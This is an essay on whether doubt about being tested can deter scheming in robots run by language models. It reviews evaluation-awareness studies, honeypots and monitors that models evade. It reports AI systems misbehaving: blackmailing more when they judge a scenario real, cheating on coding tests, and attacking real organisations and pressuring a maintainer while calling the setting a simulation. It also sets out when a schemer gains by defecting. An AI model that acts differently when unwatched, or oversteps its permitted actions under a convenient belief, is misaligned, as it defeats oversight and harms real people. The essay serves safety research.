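Outside robotics, there is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, reported that the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A robotics company therefore can't assume that a planner that fails to recognise its tests today will still fail to recognise them after more training.

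Models recognise many more tests when asked than they mention unprompted. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 records of the same model at work and asked whether each came from a test. The copy classified almost all of the records from tests for scheming as tests, but the model had identified the test in its reasoning in only 27% of the original runs. An unprompted thought is more likely to affect what a robot does, but a strategic robot would have a reason to ask itself whether it was being tested.

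In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) tried to make tests harder to recognise. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model tests another by inventing a situation and playing it out. They showed a judge model one record from a test and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the test. Their realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge chooses wrongly, so a rate of 50% would mean it was guessing.

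In five scenarios that tempted a model to cheat on a coding task, the average rate was 4.6% with Petri's usual invented material. It rose to 32.8% when Kissane and his co-authors supplied instructions, tool descriptions and code from real use. Real material helped much less in a scenario where the model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The rate stayed near 0% with real material alone, but reached 15.0% with a rewritten story and 19.3% with both changes. A test that gives a robot access to an unguarded emergency-stop circuit is also implausible, and even the best dummy circuit won't make it more plausible.

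Models also mistake real situations for tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, and when it compared pairs of real records, it tended to rate those with harmful requests as the least realistic. This slightly supports the proposal. If a robot's planner has the same bias, it may hesitate at a cabinet that a technician really left open, even if overseers have rarely staged such opportunities. But a robot that learned how often each kind of opportunity was staged would correct the bias.

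### Does suspicion change behaviour?

In Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail someone in an invented company and asked it to consider whether the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the person in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being evaluated.

The researchers didn't assign the belief. The model sorted its own runs into the two groups, so the belief may not have caused the whole difference. Whatever made a run seem real may also have made blackmail seem worthwhile, and a model that had already decided against blackmail may have been more likely to describe the scenario as a test. If the belief did cause the whole difference, this would strongly support the claim that doubt restrains an AI. It would also suggest that doubt has to be widespread to do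 much good, since a model that mistook half of its real opportunities for tests would still blackmail someone in about 31% of them.

An experiment can avoid this problem by choosing at random which runs include a clue. In *WARP*, Li, Chew and colleagues tested six models that operate web browsers on pages containing hidden instructions from an attacker. When they added an explicit sign that the session was an evaluation, the attacks succeeded 10.9 percentage points less often on one benchmark, where the ordinary success rate is about 22%. A neutral message of the same length did not have this effect, so the models were responding to what the message said, not just to the extra text.

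This is good evidence that a sign of a test can make a language model more careful. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the models weren't weighing a gain of their own against the risk of being caught. The sign may just have reminded them to look out for tricks, and a robot would benefit from that reminder whether or not it believed it was being tested.

For its 2025 system card on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic identified patterns of activity inside the model associated with recognising a situation as artificial. When researchers suppressed some of these patterns during safety tests, the model misbehaved moderately more often. This suggests that recognising tests had improved its results, although the suppression may also have disturbed other parts of its reasoning.

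Making tests more realistic doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Kissane and his co-authors made their coding tests more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more on the realistic versions, but the margin of error was large. The judge could still recognise most of the improved versions as tests, so Sonnet 4.5 may have been about as suspicious as before. It may also have cheated out of habit, whatever it believed.

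### What a model says and what moves it

All of these comparisons require some measure of what a model believes, and the model's own statements are unreliable evidence of that. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) had language models operate a simulated lunar habitat. After he removed clues that had revealed the simulation, such as a clock that stood still between two readings, the models' written reports stopped describing the habitat as simulated. But one model, Grok 4.7, still referred to a simulation in its recorded reasoning in 54 of 72 episodes, and these references were not associated with safer conduct.

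An AI system may suspect a test without mentioning it, even in its reasoning. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic reported that 7.6% of the turns in its behavioural audits showed some awareness of being evaluated. The model usually did not mention this awareness, which researchers found by examining its internal activity. A robot might therefore act on a suspicion that it is being tested without ever writing it down.

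A model can also do the opposite and ignore a judgement it has stated. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, connected GPT-6 Astra to a small physical arm and gave it instructions such as putting a knife in a toy basket. The model said no all 15 times it was asked beforehand whether it would carry out the instruction, but it attempted the task all 15 times when it was running the arm. Its instructions included the phrase "a scorer judges success", so it had a reason to think someone was assessing it. But the phrase may have encouraged it to finish the job, since it wasn't about safety.

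Grover's result concerns a judgement about harm, not a belief about tests, but it is a reason not to rely on interviews. In Grover's trials, the model mentioned the possible harm in only 3 of 464 calls and focused mostly on grasping and moving. Similarly, a robot's planner might give a sensible answer when overseers ask whether an open cabinet is likely to be a trap, but never consider the question during a delivery.

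The best-known counter-evidence on traps is a computer security study, *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026) by Prinos, Brush and Denton, which the security company Horizon3.ai summarises in its white paper *Hacking the Hackers*. The researchers had 21 language models play the role of attackers and showed them 174 pieces of information about computer systems, such as lists of files and web requests. Some contained real weaknesses and some contained traps. The models chose to attack the traps 78.5% of the time, compared with 37% for 47 human security testers in an earlier study.

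Models that voiced suspicion of a trap still attacked it 73.4% of the time. How often a model recognised traps had almost no relationship to how often it avoided them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised about 10% and fell for 68%.

The models sprang traps they had recognised, so the traps did not deter them. This is roughly what the theory behind the proposal predicts, because the models had been told to attack and had nothing to lose by choosing a trap. The study does support using traps for screening, since they exposed even attackers that could recognise them.

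The 73.4% figure may also be too high. The white paper quotes three models that took traps, and only one had suspected the trap it took. Another flagged two suspicious lines in a list and then attacked a different one, and the third model wrote that nothing looked like deliberate bait. If the scoring counted suspicion of one item as recognition of another, the figure would overstate how often models knowingly took traps. Horizon3.ai also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its paper recommends that companies plant more traps.

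### Simulated deployment in text

Williams and colleagues avoided most of the clues by building tests from conversations that people had already had with an OpenAI model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a newer model write the next reply. Everything the newer model read was genuine, so it contained little that the model could recognise as staged. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the resulting conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of each group of traditional tests.

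An AI that uses tools is harder to place in a simulated world, because each command it gives has to produce a believable result. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another language model invent the results. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. A judge saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and tried to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

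Developers can already produce text simulations that a capable model cannot reliably tell from real work, at least for the end of a session. However, the model that judged them was not the one doing the work, and it read a finished record instead of exploring the simulation. An agent that suspected it was being tested could run a command chosen to expose the simulation.

Realistic conversations also did not guarantee accurate forecasts. Williams and colleagues used the method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave after release. Their forecasts were good overall, but they underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched for something. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real computer environments, not from changes in what users asked for.

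A more basic limitation in catching a schemer is that the method only reproduces situations that have already occurred. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Overseers would have to edit the genuine record to add a rare temptation, which would bring back the problem Kissane and his co-authors had with the shutdown story.

### What carries over to a robot

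A robot whose planner is a language model receives some of its input as text, including its instructions, its tool descriptions and the error messages from its gripper. Overseers can copy all this text from real use as exactly as Williams and colleagues copied conversations, and they should, because a carelessly worded instruction could reveal a test that took a week to build.

Overseers could also replay a real shift. Suppose a warehouse keeps the camera images, joint readings and messages from a night when a technician left the cabinet open. Overseers could feed this record to a new planner up to the moment the cabinet came into view, then ask for its next step. They wouldn't have to generate any images, and the planner's response might immediately reveal any plan to disable the circuit.

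The replay would have to stop there, because the recorded footage shows what the old robot did next, not what the new planner has chosen. A cautious planner might begin by moving closer to the cabinet, which would prove nothing. It might also notice that it would not have made the earlier movements. Still, a replay takes almost no effort compared with staging the scene, and it includes opportunities that no overseer thought of.

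The results on simulated arms carry over less well. Alt's models only chose actions such as picking up and pouring, which motion-planning software then carried out. The models never had to process the feel of an object slipping, which may be one reason they rarely commented on the simulation. A robot's movement policy might detect more, since the policies Wei and colleagues trained could distinguish simulated data from real data. A planner working with such a policy might sincerely report that it did not know whether the warehouse was real, while the policy was already acting on the difference.

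Overseers would then have to find out whether the information reaches the planner. If it doesn't, the robot may push a box slightly differently in simulation but cannot use the information to decide when to defect. If developers train the planner and the movement policy as one network, as they do in many vision-language-action models, nothing obvious keeps the information from reaching the planner.

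### An experiment with a real robot

A direct test would run the same policy in a simulated building, in staged rooms and at real work, and measure both what the robot believes about its situation and what it does. For safety, researchers can't leave a live emergency-stop circuit within the robot's reach, but they could watch for minor misconduct, such as claiming to have inspected a shelf that it skipped. The opportunity for this arises on any real shift, so nobody would have to stage it there.

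Today's planners may have no particular incentive to skip inspections. The researchers could therefore train one to favor both finishing early and staying in service, so that skipping an inspection would save time but risk its removal. Without such a planner, a finding that suspicion made no difference to behavior would mean very little.

To measure how strongly the planner believes it is being tested, they could pause it at the shelf, copy it, and ask the copy for the probability that the situation is a test. They would then delete the copy and let the original continue, so that the question could not affect the original's estimate. They could also check whether the answers are accurate. For example, of the situations to which the planner gives a 70% chance of being a test, about 70% should be tests.

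Researchers would also need to change the robot's belief about whether it is being tested, because runs in which it suspects a test may differ in other ways from runs in which it doesn't. Li and colleagues' design would suit this well. In each setting, half of the runs would include a message that the shift is an evaluation, and the other half would include a message of the same length about something else. In other runs, the researchers could alter the robot's internal signal that separates tests from real work. If the robot's behavior changed while its answers stayed the same, they would know that it was acting on something its answers did not reveal.

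The number of trials is manageable. If the robot skips 30% of inspections normally and 20% when a message says that it is being evaluated, the researchers would need about 290 trials of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three settings with two messages each would take about 1,760 trials, roughly two-thirds of them on hardware. At the $2.60 per trial that Grover reports, all the trials would cost about $4,600, though the rooms, the robots and the people who reset them would cost far more. Trials of the same task tend to have similar results, so the researchers should use many different tasks and expect to need more trials than this.

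Researchers should also vary the temptation. If the robot weighs gains against losses, a modest suspicion that it is being tested should stop it from skipping a one-minute inspection but not a one-hour inspection, because skipping the longer one saves more time. Its conduct should change sharply as its estimate of the probability of a test crosses the threshold for each. If it simply becomes more careful whenever something reminds it of a test, both kinds of misconduct should decline together. The first pattern would be much better evidence for the proposal, but the experiments could use only temptations that were safe to offer, and a robot might treat a real chance to escape human control differently.

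## Is a robot in doubt safer, and is the deception acceptable?

Doubt can also make a robot more dangerous. A robot that mistakes a real warehouse for a simulation may drive past a worker at full speed because it thinks there is nobody to hurt. A robot that is careless when it thinks nothing is at stake could do this without plotting against its operators.

| What the robot thinks | If the setting is simulated | If the setting is real |
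|---|---|---|
| It is simulated | A schemer behaves and passes. A careless robot cuts corners and hurts nobody. | A schemer behaves, as the overseers hoped. A careless robot cuts corners and may hurt someone. |
| It is real | A schemer defects and the overseers catch it. A careless robot takes care. | A schemer defects and does harm. A careless robot takes care. |

Mistaking a real warehouse for a simulation restrains a scheming robot but makes a careless one even less careful, and overseers usually won't know which kind they have.

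One level of doubt may still suit both. Suppose that all tests are simulated and that the robot puts the probability of a simulation at $p$. Let $c$ be what taking care costs it, such as the time lost by slowing down, and $H$ the harm it thinks carelessness would do to real people, on the same scale. It takes care as long as $(1-p)H > c$. A schemer that would gain $G$ from defecting and lose $L$ by failing a test holds back only if $p$ is above $G/(G+L)$. Both behave well when

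$$\frac{G}{G+L} < p < 1-\frac{c}{H},$$

and there is such a range only if $H$ is more than $1+G/L$ times $c$. If the schemer's gain is 99 times its loss, the careless robot has to rate the harm at more than 100 times the cost of care. A crushed hand is far worse than a hundred two-second delays, so a robot that weighed injuries properly would slow down even if it was slightly over 99% sure that the worker was an image. It might stop bothering about dented parcels, though, and a robot whose training rewarded speed might misjudge injuries too.

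Tests staged in real buildings avoid much of this problem, because a robot can be 99% sure it is being tested and still know that the worker in front of it is a real person who could be hurt. The danger returns if the robot assumes that the worker is a dummy, or that a hidden observer will cut its power in time.

### Models that took real targets for an exercise

The best evidence on this error comes from cybersecurity exercises in which overseers asked language models, none of which controlled a robot, to attack something. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations while looking for fictional targets. The prompts described the setting as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of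 a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real company in all four of its runs and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

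In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to a false belief that the models had held "arguably reasonably". By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the models. It suspected them of motivated reasoning, meaning that they interpreted new evidence to preserve a convenient belief, and of recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It still thought that the false statement about internet access had contributed. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, had pressed the company in a letter for evidence beyond the transcripts for much the same reason.

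The September analysis gives good reason for the change of mind. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment about 1% of the time. The researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, with and without added signs that the internet was real. With the signs, the model mentioned that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of replays either way. A blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from taking its original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

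The supposed simulation therefore seems to have been partly an excuse. This is worse for the proposal than an honest mistake, which better evidence would correct. An agent intent on finishing its task can use whatever doubt remains, and the proposal requires some doubt to remain permanently. The excuse can also mislead the overseers' tools. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat it as having no real consequences.

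These cases give little evidence about whether doubt would deter a scheming AI, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise. The models had also been told to attack as part of the test, so they had no reason to expect a penalty for doing it.

The error can also occur without a misconfigured test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

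iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that the website was probably genuine. It nevertheless appears to have decided that the developers using the site were part of the exercise. A robot could make the same mistake in a staged test or at work, by accepting that the building is real and taking the people in it for props.

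Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Evidently, a model can face the same ambiguity and usually avoid attacking real people.

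Warnings worked much better before the attack than during it. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that adding a warning about real people to the model's notes beforehand cut the 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2% of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5%. If robots are similar, overseers should tell them at the start of a shift that the people around them are real, rather than rely on a warning once an arm is moving.

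The closest result with actual robots comes from Fazl Barez, writing for the Oxford Martin School. He and his colleagues found that robots run by language models refused openly malicious commands but accepted them when they were presented as dialogue for a film script. A commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as targets for an imagined attack. Barez thinks its AI did not recognize the real consequences. But fictional framings also get harmful answers out of chatbots, so the script may instead have bypassed a rule about which requests to refuse, without changing what the robot took to be real.

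### A well-meaning robot in doubt

Doubt could also hinder a robot that is neither scheming nor careless. Suppose it hears a worker shouting behind a locked door that it has orders never to force. The worker may be trapped, or the overseers may be playing a recording to test whether the robot breaks rules when it has a good excuse. If the robot puts the probability of a test at $p$, values a rescue at $B$, and would lose $L$ by failing a test, it will force the door only when $(1-p)B > pL$. A robot that is 99% sure of a test has to value the rescue at more than 99 times its own future work. The same calculation that keeps a scheming robot away from the emergency-stop circuit can therefore stop a well-meaning one from attempting a rescue.

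Overseers could promise never to withdraw a robot for attempting a rescue, but a scheming robot could then excuse misbehavior by claiming that it had heard shouting. They could also keep honeypots out of emergencies, but an emergency would then be a sign that the situation was real, and a scheming robot could wait for one before misbehaving. It is probably better to give the robot something safe to do at once, such as sounding an alarm and calling a person who can free a trapped worker. A false alarm wastes only a few minutes, so the robot needn't first decide whether the worker is real.

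A robot that suspects its colleagues are actors may also treat them strangely. It might ignore a cry of pain because it thinks the cry is scripted, or try to impress observers who aren't there. Anthropic noticed something similar in February 2026, when a language model in training was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that hadn't mentioned one. The company traced the habit to training tasks that did mention a reviewer, and went back three days to a version that had not yet learned it. A robot with the same habit might stop to describe how carefully it was lowering a box while a worker waited for it to move.

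### Training a robot to treat every setting as real

Developers could try to fix these problems by training the robot to treat every setting as real. But if the training made it *believe* that every setting was real, $p$ would fall to zero and the deterrent would disappear. A schemer with this belief would defect at its first good opportunity. This would help the overseers catch it if the opportunity was a honeypot, but nothing would restrain it if the opportunity was genuine. A capable robot that had read about simulators also might not keep the belief for long.

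Developers could instead teach the robot to *act* as though any person it meets may be real, whatever it believes. It would then take care whenever $H$ is greater than $c$, without discounting the harm by $1-p$. This training would not change a schemer's calculation, because a schemer weighs its own gains against its own losses. At least in theory, then, developers could train a robot to take care and still use its doubt to deter scheming.

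If the training worked on every robot and covered every kind of misconduct, there would be no need to deter robots by keeping them in doubt. But a scheming robot could behave as carefully throughout training as one on which the training had worked, so the developers could not tell the two apart by their conduct. Doubt would therefore remain useful as a safeguard in case the training had failed on some robots.

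Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model writes in its reasoning that it is in a simulation. By this standard, a robot that runs over a simulated worker would fail even if it had correctly identified the worker as simulated. Engineers who want a collision, for instance to test a bumper, can ask for one.

There is some evidence that training helps language models. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the older model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The 30% rate might therefore overstate how often they would harm real people, or the models might still treat the belief that a setting is simulated as an excuse for harmful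 actions.

Instructions are less reliable than trained habits. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped immediately in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since the reminder, and a robot takes many more steps than that in a shift.

### People who never agreed to be in a test

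Unlike a simulated test, a staged one can injure a passer-by. Alt and colleagues point out that many unsafe situations can't ethically be recreated in the real world, partly because people might wander into them. Overseers can ask warehouse staff to consent in advance to tests on unannounced dates, so that the robot doesn't learn the dates either. They can't easily ask a lorry driver, a visitor or a guest in a home where a robot works, and a toddler can't consent at all. The software maintainer in AISI's exercise didn't know he was dealing with a model under test.

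Overseers also have to plan for what bystanders will do. If an actor pretends to be hurt, a worker who doesn't know about the test may run in front of the robot to help. A staged test should be safe even if the robot does the worst thing it can and everyone nearby reacts naturally.

Existing safety rules offer limited guidance. According to Alt and colleagues, robot standards mostly aim to prevent collisions with dangerous force, and most jobs that require contact still need fences or similar equipment. The standards don't cover indirect harm, such as a robot handing a knife to a toddler, and a honeypot may well be designed to expose that sort of harm. Fences that operators put up only for staged tests would also reveal to the robot that it was being tested.

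Nobody knows who would be liable if a robot injured someone. Barez names the user who gave the command, the company that built the body and the firm that trained the model as possible defendants, and says the laws that seem to apply are untested in such cases. In a staged test, the overseers who arranged the temptation could be defendants too. If they unlocked a cabinet to see what the robot would do, they could not plead an accident, as an operator could if a technician had forgotten to lock it. A court might also take their preparations as proof that they foresaw the danger.

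### False beliefs as a means of control

Overseers might accept these risks and still ask whether they should mislead the robot. *Deluding AIs* (Evans, 2025) discusses controlling AI systems in general by giving them false beliefs. For example, developers might give a model wrong information about making weapons, or convince it that a very powerful AI watches everything it does. They might also convince it that nobody reads its reasoning, so that it reasons more openly.

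A result from the Mythos 5 investigation slightly supports this last idea. Only 13% of the model's answers to follow-up questions included an admission that its actions might be doing real harm, but this rose to 27% when the researchers falsely described the question as a private note that operators would not read. Combining this small lie with the proposal would be awkward, however, because overseers would be telling the robot that they might be watching its movements but would never read its thoughts.

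Evans also lists ways deception can fail. Developers can't easily predict what else a model will infer from a false belief, so it may behave unexpectedly. It may also see through the deception, either because the falsehood contradicts other things it has learned or because the supporting material comes from a dubious source. Overseers can watch for this and intervene if the model has to reason at length to work it out, but they will have no warning if it can do so silently. In March 2025, Evans thought models would probably struggle with more than two steps of silent reasoning, but later models may be better at it.

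Suppose overseers tell a robot that they stage nine open cabinets for every real one, when they actually stage one a year. The robot can discover the lie just by comparing the claim with the fleet's repair records, and it then has reason to doubt everything else they say.

The deterrent works only if the robot believes what its overseers say about the consequences of a test. Ordinary safety also depends on trust, because a robot that has often met false warnings may ignore a true one about a wet floor or a person inside a machine. Anthropic's advice to evaluators after the 2026 incidents fits this concern, since it tells them to write limits as instructions, such as "you should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.

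The conflict is sharpest when overseers tell a robot "this is real". A plain statement of this kind stopped Mythos 5 from taking its original route, so overseers would want a robot to believe it in an emergency. But if they said it only during real work, the robot could use it to tell real work from tests, just as it could use sharp camera images if every test were blurred. To keep the robot uncertain, they would also have to say it in many tests, where it would be a lie.

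Overseers can get much of the deterrent effect without lying. They could truthfully tell the robot that some of its opportunities to misbehave are traps, that they won't say which, and that they will take it out of service if it takes one. Employers tell staff something similar about unannounced inspections. But unlike the robot, an employee can resign and doesn't have to wonder whether her colleagues are real. Keeping a robot in that kind of doubt for years could be a serious wrong if robots turn out to have interests of their own. Otherwise, the case for honesty rests on how the deception affects people and the overseers' control.

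An honest scheme would work best if every test were physical. If overseers used no dummies, they could truthfully tell the robot, during both tests and ordinary work, that everyone it meets is a real person who can be hurt. This would give the robot a reason to be careful with people without revealing whether the open cabinet was a trap. But the overseers would have to give up secret tests in simulation and pay people to stage every trap in a real building.
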